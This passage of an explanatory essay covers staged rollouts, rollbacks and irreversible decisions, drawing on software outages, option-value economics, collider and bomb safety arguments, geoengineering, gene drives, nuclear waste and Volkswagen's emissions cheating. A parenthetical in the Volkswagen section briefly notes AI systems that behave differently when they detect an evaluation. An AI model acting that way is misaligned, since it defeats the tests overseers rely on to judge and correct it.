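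A rough calculation shows how much damage the delays from staging would have to do to justify instant release. Meyers said that CrowdStrike had gone a decade without such an incident. Suppose that instant release causes one outage like that of July 2024 every ten years, and that staging would avoid 90 percent of the damage. Staging then prevents, on average, 9 percent of the damage from such an outage each year. It is worthwhile if the delays let through attacks that do less damage than that each year. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this, and the answer surely depends on whether the delay is ten minutes or a day.

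But the delay can often be short. A wait of a few minutes would probably have revealed the CrowdStrike fault. Many changes that companies release instantly are also not urgent. CrowdStrike's faulty rule was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the tool that Cloudflare switched off in December had no effect on customers' traffic. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. A company could reserve instant release for attacks already under way and send everything else through at least a brief canary.

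Staff may bypass the safeguards that stop a faulty change from spreading. On October 9, 2025, Microsoft engineers were manually cleaning up faulty data in Azure Front Door, a service that directs users to websites and applications. The service's safeguards had already blocked the data, but the clean-up bypassed them. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, put the impact on availability at about 6 percent in Europe and 16 percent in Africa.

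### Faults that appear after the waiting period

Azure Front Door failed again on October 29, this time after a change that had passed every gate. Microsoft released customers' settings changes in stages and checked the health of its servers at each stage. It waited only about a minute between stages because customers expect these changes to take effect worldwide within five to ten minutes.

That day, an unusual sequence of valid changes produced data that made the servers crash, but only about five minutes after they received it. According to Microsoft's review of the incident, reproduced in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025), the data reached a test stage at 15:36 and most of the network by 15:39. The first crashes came at 15:41. At 15:43 the safeguards blocked all further changes, but by 15:45 the crashes had spread to every site.

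Even a larger first stage would have had almost no chance of detecting the problem, because Microsoft had finished checking the servers before any of them could fail.

Microsoft lengthened the waiting periods, so a change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network. This could catch a fault that takes five minutes to develop, but it slowed every customer's changes and would still miss a fault that takes a day. Microsoft also tried to make faults appear sooner. The crash had occurred while the servers were clearing out old data in the background. The servers now fully process new settings immediately, so incompatible data should cause a visible failure within ten seconds. For faults of this kind, that is better than waiting because it makes detection more likely without much delay. Tiwari and colleagues also described plans for a "Food Taster", a separate process on each server that loads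 new settings first and handles no customer traffic. Microsoft hoped this would let it shorten the waiting periods again.

### Rollbacks that depend on what has broken

The October 29 fault also damaged Microsoft's ability to roll back. The system kept a copy of the last settings to pass every check so it could restore them automatically. The faulty settings passed every check, so they overwrote the good copy before the first crash. Engineers chose to remove the faulty settings by hand rather than restore an older version. The servers then had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' settings, and the service did not fully recover until more than eight hours after the first crashes.

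Cloudflare's engineers normally reach their repair tools through the company's own security products, and during both outages those products kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill on April 7, 2026.

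A rollback is more dependable if each machine can carry it out alone. On September 30, 2026, a pause in updates to some of Microsoft's network gateways ended, and many updates resumed at almost the same time. The gateways restarted and requested their settings from a central service, which was overloaded. Microsoft updates redundant gateways one after another so that a customer always has a working connection. But its system marked gateways as healthy before they had recovered their settings and then restarted their partners, so some customers lost both connections. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the gateways kept requesting their settings for about 30 minutes. Each then switched to the last good copy it had stored locally, and the connections came back. The central service recovered more than three hours later.

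## Reversible choices and the value of waiting

Being able to roll back a change protects an institution that acts before it knows whether the change is sound. When no rollback is possible, waiting until more is known can offer similar protection. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how economists should value waiting.

In a 1974 example from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, a government must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much each is worth. It can still log a preserved forest later, but it cannot restore a felled one within any useful time. If it expects to learn more, preserving the forest has an extra benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected payoffs leaves out. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. It exists only if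 the payoffs are uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and better information may arrive before the final decision. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a project that it could never undo. The project has a 60 percent chance of a net benefit of 100 and a 40 percent chance of a net loss of 120. If the government waits a year, it can find out which outcome to expect, but the delay reduces any net benefit by a tenth.

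| Choice | If the project is good | If the project is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −120 | 12 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then build without learning anything | +90 | −120 | 6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if the project is good | +90 | 0 | 54 |

Waiting to learn the truth is worth more than four times as much as building now. A simple cost-benefit analysis still favors building now because it compares only the first two rows.

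The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, 48. It equals the expected loss that the information prevents, 0.4 × 120. The delay itself costs 6, because it reduces the value of building without new information from 12 to 6. The net gain from waiting is therefore 42. (The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for this smaller figure.)

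Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that economists have sometimes confused quasi-option value with the net gain from waiting. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net gain can be. If the delay leaves a fraction k of the benefit, waiting is worth 60k, which is less than the 12 from building now once k falls below a fifth. If only a tenth of the benefit is left, waiting is worth 6, so the government should build now even though the information is still valuable. Bernanke (1980) gave the same rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. A firm should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain.

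Few studies have estimated how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count their benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than three quarters of what people would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and the payment was hypothetical.

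### When waiting teaches nothing

The gain from waiting depends on someone using the time to learn. If a government delays the project for a year without paying for any research, the expected value is 6 (third row of the table), which is lower than if it had built at once.

Sometimes the only way to get the information is to start the project. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They think such cases are less common in environmental policy, because the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting down the trees.

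As with the oil field, waiting reveals little about many untestable risks. Another year with an empty reservoir would have taught the engineers at Teton Dam little about how the dam would behave when full. But it would have given the builders time to finish the outlets, so a delay can sometimes make rollback possible even when it provides no information.

If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it can still run a pilot. Suppose that it can build a tenth of the project now, that this reveals whether the rest will succeed, and that costs and benefits are proportional to size. The first tenth is worth 0.1 × 12, and the rest is worth 0.9 × 54 if the government builds it a year later and only if the pilot succeeds. The total is 49.8, almost as much as waiting for free information.

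The pilot does not have to be very reliable. If it exposes a bad project with detection probability d, and never raises a false alarm, the plan is worth

0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × (6 + 48d)

This is more than 12 whenever d exceeds one in eight. The required probability is this low because delay sacrifices little compared with the possible loss.

How much the government should build depends on how quickly the information improves with size. If the smallest pilot reveals everything, the government should build that one. If larger pilots reveal more, but with diminishing returns, Fisher and Hanemann note that an intermediate size may be best.

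### When precautions are irreversible too

The forest example has only one irreversible choice, but many real decisions have at least two. Climate policy is one such case. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to emit less until the damage is better understood. But a country that replaces its power stations cannot get its money back if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to invest less in the meantime. Kolstad (1996) analysed these opposing effects in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Results from later models differ on which effect is stronger.

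Governments can also adopt temporary precautions. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* models climate policy and finds that a temporary carbon tax sometimes does better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A precaution is easier to justify early if it can be reduced or ended should the risk prove smaller than expected.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that when a choice is all-or-nothing and settles everything that follows, the prospect of better information always weakens the case for making it now. He also found that a planner who can pave over any share of a region's farmland should pave less of it when they expect to learn more.

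But the result does not hold for a person deciding how much to save. Expecting to learn more about her investments gives her a reason to save more now, because she cannot get back money she has spent. It also gives her a reason to spend more now, because better information will help her invest the rest more successfully. Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. The prospect of learning makes her save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

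*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found a similar threshold for a substance that accumulates and may prove toxic. In its model, expected scientific progress justifies using less of the substance today only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must again be below 1. Economists often assume a higher value, in which case the prospect of learning would be a reason to use more of the substance now.

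These results concern only the additional effect of expecting to learn. The danger itself may still be great enough to justify strict limits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but accepts that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

Epstein's most relevant result for one-shot decisions concerns all-or-nothing choices. If the choice is whether to do something that nobody can undo, the prospect of useful information is a reason to wait, though the disadvantages of delay may outweigh it.

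### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology may also become harder to change while we wait to learn about it. This is half of Collingridge's control dilemma. He described the other half in *The Social Control of Technology* (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

His main example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Later, everyone could see these effects, but by then much else depended on cars. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that a mature technology is hard to change because many other technologies are tied to it and would have to change too.

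Collingridge thought that better forecasting could not solve the problem. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

In the worked example, suppose the government could build the project in a removable form, so that a failure would cost 20 in total instead of 120. Building now would then be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20, or 52. The government should be willing to pay up to 40 extra for the removable form if its only alternative is to build the permanent one now.

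Croy objects that Collingridge's advice depends on the forecasts he had ruled out. The removable form is worth 40 because failure is likely and costly. If the chance of failure were 1 percent, it would be worth only 1. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or how much damage the pollution would do, so nobody could have said how much flexibility was worth buying. He also argues that counting options is no guide, since every decision closes some and opens others, and what matters is whether the useful ones remain. (Designers of algorithms meant to preserve an AI agent's options face the same difficulty.)

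The objection is sound, but a rough forecast is often enough. If the removable form costs an extra 5, it is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above 5 percent. Croy himself points out that people are seldom completely ignorant. Someone introducing electric cars in 1990, for example, could predict their effects much better than anyone could have predicted those of the first cars. He suggests developing several versions of a new technology, including some that are easy to correct, until there is enough evidence to choose between them. Pilots and staged rollouts may similarly reveal a problem before many people depend on the technology.

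### Reversible on paper, irreversible in practice

Officials may call a decision reversible because a law permits them to undo it or an engineer knows how, even if undoing it would take unreasonable effort or expense. CrowdStrike, for example, could withdraw its update, but doing so did not revive the machines that had crashed. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, sensibly treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade if everyone stopped the activity and how much of the remainder people could remove.

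A choice is often hard to reverse because people come to depend on it. A city could legally close its roads to cars, but people have chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they can drive. Dependence can develop quickly, as in Kenya, where the temporary contract teachers had permanent jobs within a year.

Money already spent is another obstacle. The OECD chapter mentions fishing fleets, a standard example of equipment with only one use. If a government helps to expand a fleet and later learns that there are too few fish, it cannot recover the money spent on the boats, and their owners have a strong reason to keep fishing.

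US federal law requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, discusses a 1989 case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, considered when a court should temporarily stop a project that had gone ahead without a proper study. Breyer argued that even a thorough later study might come too late, partly because of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". He concluded that courts should count this as a possible irreparable harm when deciding whether to halt construction.

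Psychology is only part of the explanation. Suppose a dam costs 100 to build, and bad news reduces its expected benefit to 60. Nobody should start building it, but if the builders have already spent 70, finishing it costs 30 and brings 60, so even someone with no attachment to the project should finish it. Stopping would be worthwhile only if the expected benefit fell below 30. A decision gate late in construction is therefore much less likely to stop a poor project than the same gate before construction begins, unless the dam is dangerous as well as uneconomic.

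Released information is especially hard to take back. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. AOL removed the file within days, but other people had already copied it, and reporters soon identified one of the users from her searches.

The worked example can show how much these obstacles matter. Let r be the chance that the government really would remove a failed project. Building the removable form now is worth

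0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × [20r + 120(1 − r)]

which simplifies to 12 + 40r. If removal is certain, this is 52. If there is only an even chance of removal, it is 32. Suppose that a delay would cost a third of the benefit, so that waiting to learn the truth is worth 40. Building now is then better only if the chance of removal is above 70 percent. An institution that has never reversed a decision of this kind should not assume that it will.

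### When inaction is irreversible

Waiting can also do permanent harm. A company that delays an oil project for five years loses five years of production. A patient may die while a regulator studies a drug. American courts recognised in forestry cases that blocking a logging road could keep workers from removing diseased trees and let the disease spread. If waiting a year in the worked example caused separate harm of more than 42, the government should build now despite the risk.

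Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because nobody can get the time back. A couple who spend July in Greece cannot spend the same July somewhere else. It is therefore more useful to compare how large and how likely the permanent losses are on each side. An extremely small forest may be impossible to replace, but that alone does not justify expensive measures to protect it.

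This is also a difficulty for the precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting on uncertain dangers. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considered such weak versions quite sensible. He objected to stronger versions that demand precautions against any possible harm, because the precautions may be harmful too. For example, a country that gives up coal to protect the climate may rely more on nuclear power, and a strong version could forbid both.

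*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed a narrower rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should be willing to pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. The payment is like the price of a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share later at a fixed price. The judge Richard Posner made a similar argument for modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, which he described as buying an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost.

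Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, beyond the loss of future options. When a species dies out, people may object that something unique has gone and that money cannot truly replace it. He does not think this makes a species infinitely valuable, since people still decide how much to spend on protecting it. But a regulator who has counted option value may still have left out part of the loss.

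Critics question how much guidance the principle gives. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, say that the economic basis for such advice is weak because other effects intervene, including people's willingness to pass on more wealth when the future is more uncertain. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it makes little sense for people today to pay for the problems of future generations, who will probably be richer. Sunstein acknowledges that later generations may be better able to deal with environmental damage, but replies that delay could also leave them with far fewer ways to do so. He concedes that there is no formula for applying his principle. Under it, regulators include the value of flexibility in their estimates, but the answer still depends on the size of the losses on each side.

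He also notes that flexibility is sometimes undesirable. People may want to bind themselves in advance because they expect to be under pressure or to judge badly later. Investigators who adopt a stopping rule in a drug trial, for example, give up the freedom to continue after a serious reaction so that volunteers can leave the trial unharmed.

Politicians may have less reason to wait than society does. A minister who delays a popular project takes the blame for the delay, while a successor may benefit from the information gained by waiting. In the model in *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, precaution is more often the right choice for a decision-maker who will also make the later decision, and elected decision-makers choose it less often than would be best for society.

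## Where trials, stages and margins cannot work

Pilots and staged rollouts work only if they reveal a harm while people can still stop. For some decisions, no trial design can do this. People facing such decisions have relied on theory, natural events similar to what they planned, or containment, and some have chosen not to act.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, worried that the explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could heat more air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. No small experiment could have ruled this out, because a stronger explosion might start the reaction even if a weaker one did not. A test that did start it would have killed everyone.

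Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb, estimated that the risk of it igniting the atmosphere was very low. But when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024).

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret 1946 report. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor".

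Because they had no measurements, they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused at practically every collision that was energetic enough, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous of the likely reactions. Even so, the energy loss always exceeded the gain. The loss was thousands of times the gain at lower temperatures, and the ratio fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

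There were two protections besides the ratio of 1.6, which looks uncomfortably small. Trinity was roughly a hundred million times too weak to heat enough air to that temperature. Electrons would also have passed energy to light, which would have increased the loss.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still mentioned the "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if the water contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does. Even then, the bomb would have to yield 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 for the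 largest ever exploded.

### When the argument may be wrong

Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman complained that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give this kind of worry a precise form. A calculation tells us the probability of a catastrophe only if its argument is sound. Let c be the calculated probability, w the chance that the argument is wrong, and h the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong. The overall probability is

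c(1 − w) + hw

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The same is true of the structure whose calculated chance of failure was 1 in a trillion.

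A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also retract only some of the papers that contain serious errors. (Ord and colleagues themselves repeat the explanation of Castle Bravo's yield that Bates and Chadwick later rejected.)

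Their main example is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, began operating in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps to reach that figure. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

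The safety argument had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would have been around to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

Some physicists have quoted far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance of an error in the argument must be far greater than that, however good the physics.

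If the calculated risk is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it could raise the risk but could hardly lower it. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, they say, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

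Choosing a value for h is much harder. Suppose society would accept a collider that caused at most 1,000 expected deaths, in a world of 6.5 billion people. Then hw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, h must be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had justified such a low value. A defender of the collider could fairly say that most errors in a safety argument do not make its conclusion false. For example, if a calculation shows a millionfold margin, a tenfold error hardly matters.

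The best remedy is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion. The analysis of the Large Hadron Collider had three arguments that any tiny black holes it produced would be harmless. First, they should evaporate. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, so natural ones would have been trapped in the Earth long ago. Third, if they were stable, neutral and fast-growing, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if all three depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, that chance is at least 1 in 1,000.

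The atmosphere calculation also had independent support. In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in 2020, Bethe noted that the material around an atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions in that material should therefore be even less frequent than in stars, which burn for billions of years. This comparison does not depend on the details of the energy balance, so an error in one argument would probably not have affected the other.

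### Cooling the planet

Theory worked well for judging whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere because physicists only had to show that one quantity always exceeded another. Solar geoengineering needs much more detailed predictions, such as how the monsoon will change, and there is only one climate to test them on.

Sulphur dioxide added to the stratosphere would form reflective droplets that cool the Earth. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test this method without in effect deploying it. A small trial could test the spraying equipment and the first hours of droplet formation. But at full scale, new sulphur would enter air that already contained droplets, and theory suggests that the existing droplets would grow. Larger droplets cool the Earth less effectively, so the operators would need even more sulphur. A trial in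 clean air could not show how serious this problem would be.

A small trial's effect on the climate would also be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The volcanic eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 emitted 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the Earth cooled by about 0.5°C the next year. Two eruptions in 2008 and 2009 emitted 1.5 and 2 million tonnes and had no measurable effect. Robock and his colleagues concluded that researchers would need to inject about 5 million tonnes a year for a decade to measure an effect. In their simulations, that amount weakened the African and Asian monsoons, which could threaten the food and water of more than two billion people.

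A rough calculation shows how quickly a trial becomes impractical as it gets smaller. Suppose global average temperature varies randomly by about 0.1°C from year to year, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the cooling when they compare some years of injection with the same number of years before it.

| Cooling caused by the trial | Years of injection needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5°C | less than 1 |
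| 0.1°C | 16 |
| 0.05°C | 63 |

In ten years, scientists could detect cooling of about 0.13°C. This helps explain why *Can we test geoengineering?* argues that a trial below full scale could be informative within a decade. Robock and his colleagues could reply that such a trial would still deliberately change the climate of every country. Rainfall in a single region also varies much more than global temperature, so the trial might confirm the cooling but miss a drought.

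If a large programme ended suddenly, the warming it had been holding back would return much faster than it would have arrived without the programme. Robock and his colleagues also expected the companies and workers involved to lobby to keep it going. The programme would therefore be easy to stop only at the beginning, when there is little cooling to lose and little evidence of harm.

Outdoor research has hardly begun. In 2024 Harvard University cancelled a small balloon experiment that its researchers had planned for years. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) proposes a programme structured like clinical trials and puts the field in phase 0. The times and costs in this table come from Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, which sets out the full plan.

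| Phase | Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory work and existing observations | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| 1 | Outdoor releases of about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| 2 | A larger, sustained release to track how the particles spread around the world | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| 3 | Slowly increasing cooling, with constant monitoring | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

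Gates separate the last three phases. Independent parties should agree the criteria for passing each gate in advance. If the evidence does not meet them, researchers repeat the work or the programme stops. Today's models differ by about a factor of two in how much cooling they predict from a tonne of sulphur. Gruener estimates that this uncertainty could fall by about a quarter in phase 1 and by up to two thirds in total by the end of phase 2.

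The plan does not overcome Robock's objection, because the effect on rainfall would first become visible in phase 3, when deployment begins. The 10 tonnes in phase 1 are 1/500,000 of what he and his colleagues thought a climate test would need each year. But by phase 3 the models would be better, and the operators could start with so little cooling that stopping would do little harm.

No international body has the power to enforce such gates. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while its governance lags behind. Heatmap News's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (November 2026) reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

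### Trials that spread by themselves

A geoengineering trial ends when people stop spraying, but a gene drive can keep spreading through a wild population after a small release. It spreads because an organism passes this genetic modification on to more than the usual half of its offspring. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

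In the staging formula, a first stage that covers a share f of the population saves a fraction d(1 − f) of the loss. A self-sustaining gene drive keeps spreading after release, so f keeps growing whatever the researchers decide at the gate. As f approaches 1, the saving approaches zero, even if the researchers detect the problem perfectly.

Isolating a trial may not contain it. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a virus against wild rabbits in a quarantined area on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast. That October the virus reached the mainland, probably carried by flies, and then spread across much of the country. The government had intended to release it if the trial went well, but it escaped before anyone could decide. New Zealand's government refused to allow the same virus in 1997, and farmers illegally introduced it within weeks.

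Isolation is also more likely to fail the longer a trial lasts. An island with a 5 percent chance of losing its isolation each year has a 40 percent chance of losing it within ten years.

The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes recommends moving from the laboratory to confined trials, then staged open releases, then long-term monitoring. As an additional safeguard, Target Malaria, an international research group, planned to start with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive, so that the modification would die out, and to consider a self-sustaining drive only much later. In 2019 it released sterile males in a village in Burkina Faso.

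A self-limiting release can show how far modified mosquitoes fly, how long they survive, and whether the researchers can monitor them and keep the trust of local people, but not what happens when a modification persists for years and crosses borders. Some proposed drives would fade after a limited number of generations, or would spread only if people released large numbers of insects. A trial of one of these would be more informative than a trial of sterile males and easier to end than a trial of a self-sustaining drive. But making the first release of a self-sustaining drive is still almost the same as deciding to deploy it, so governments should require nearly as much evidence for that release as for deployment.

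In August 2025 Target Malaria released a second kind of self-limiting mosquito in Burkina Faso. Within two weeks, after protests, the government ordered it to stop all its work in the country. In October members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically modified wild species and adopted a policy of judging each case separately. By the end of 2025 nobody was known to have released a gene drive into the wild.

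Abstention prevents the harm that a release might cause, and a government can reconsider it later. But it does nothing about malaria, and the Burkinabè order stopped even the work that could have shown whether the government's caution was justified. Abstention also works only if everyone who could make a release abstains, as the rabbit virus showed.

### Waste that outlasts every trial

Finland and Sweden plan to bury spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters with 5-centimetre walls, surrounded by clay, more than 400 metres down in hard rock. The canisters should remain intact for 100,000 years. Engineers can test copper in a laboratory for only a few decades, so they also need evidence from much longer periods.

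Some of that evidence comes from the Swedish warship Kronan, which sank in the Baltic Sea in 1676. One of its bronze cannons lay partly buried in clay for about three centuries. Bronze is mostly copper, and researchers estimated that the cannon had corroded by about 0.15 thousandths of a millimetre a year. At that rate, a canister would lose 15 millimetres in 100,000 years, less than a third of its wall thickness.

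This evidence is useful, but relying on it means extrapolating from 300 years to a period more than 300 times as long. The cannon was also never exposed to the heat and radiation of nuclear fuel. Even a small difference in conditions could matter, because corrosion 3.4 times as fast would eat through the wall within that period.

Geologists can find much older examples. The uranium ore at Cigar Lake in Canada is about 1.3 billion years old and lies some 430 metres down in wet rock, partly enclosed by clay. So little of it has moved that there is no sign of it at the surface. This suggests that clay and the right water chemistry can hold uranium for far longer than any repository needs to.

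People can study only the natural analogues that survived. If water had dissolved nine out of ten ancient uranium deposits, geologists would still find the tenth and might conclude that such deposits are stable. An analogue shows that something can last, but not how often it does. It is more persuasive when geologists can explain why the material lasted, because engineers can then check whether their site has the same conditions.

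Experts can also disagree about what the evidence means. Some Swedish researchers argued that copper could corrode even in water without oxygen, which the canisters' designers had considered practically impossible. In 2018 a Swedish court advised the government not to approve the repository without better evidence about the canisters. The country's radiation safety authority supported approval, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

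Repositories may also fail early for reasons unrelated to geology. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico opened in 1999 to store military waste in a layer of ancient salt. In 2014 a drum burst and released radioactive material, because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an unsuitable organic cat litter. No natural analogue could have revealed this, but staged filling and monitoring can catch such mistakes. France requires its planned repository to remain reversible for at least a century, so that later generations can change the design or retrieve the waste. Safety over the tens of thousands of years after that has to be judged from theory and natural analogues.

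### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted too much pollution from their first day on the road, but official tests could not detect it. The company's engineers had written software that recognised a laboratory test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers.

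More tests of the same kind would have been useless. If a regulator had tested 10,000 of these cars and all had passed, the regulator would have estimated from the rule of three that fewer than 1 in 3,300 were faulty, when all of them were. That estimate is valid only if cars behave the same way in tests as on the road.

Researchers discovered the problem by measuring cars in ordinary use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. They published the results in May 2014. A BMW generally kept to the limit for nitrogen oxides, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory.

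Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception only in September 2015, after the regulator threatened to withhold approval for its new models. It had sold about 11 million cars worldwide with the deceptive software.

The European Union has required road tests for new car models since 2017. These make cheating harder, but a car's software might still recognise the portable instruments or a typical test route. A roadside sensor that measures the exhaust of passing cars is more reliable in this respect, though less precise, because the car has no signal that a test is taking place. (AI systems that act differently when they detect an evaluation raise a similar problem.)

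### Vaccines in a pandemic

A trial may also be possible but take too long. Developing a vaccine has often taken ten years or more, and in 2020 COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day. Developers saved time mainly by overlapping the usual phases of testing.

Pfizer and BioNTech began testing COVID-19 vaccine candidates on small groups of volunteers in Germany and the United States in April and May 2020. They used early results on side effects and immune responses to choose a candidate and a dose. On July 27, while they were still following the first volunteers, they started a trial of the chosen vaccine that eventually enrolled about 43,500 people. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. By November, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on December 11.

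The pandemic helped speed up the trial. The developers had planned the final analysis for when 164 participants had fallen ill, and a trial reaches such a number sooner when the disease is common.

Much of the overlap risked money more than people. Companies began producing vaccines before they knew whether they worked, and governments ordered doses in advance. Australia had agreed to buy 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland. In December 2020 the developers dropped it because it made some volunteers test falsely positive for HIV. Australia lost money and a potential vaccine, but the developers had found the problem before the vaccine reached the public.

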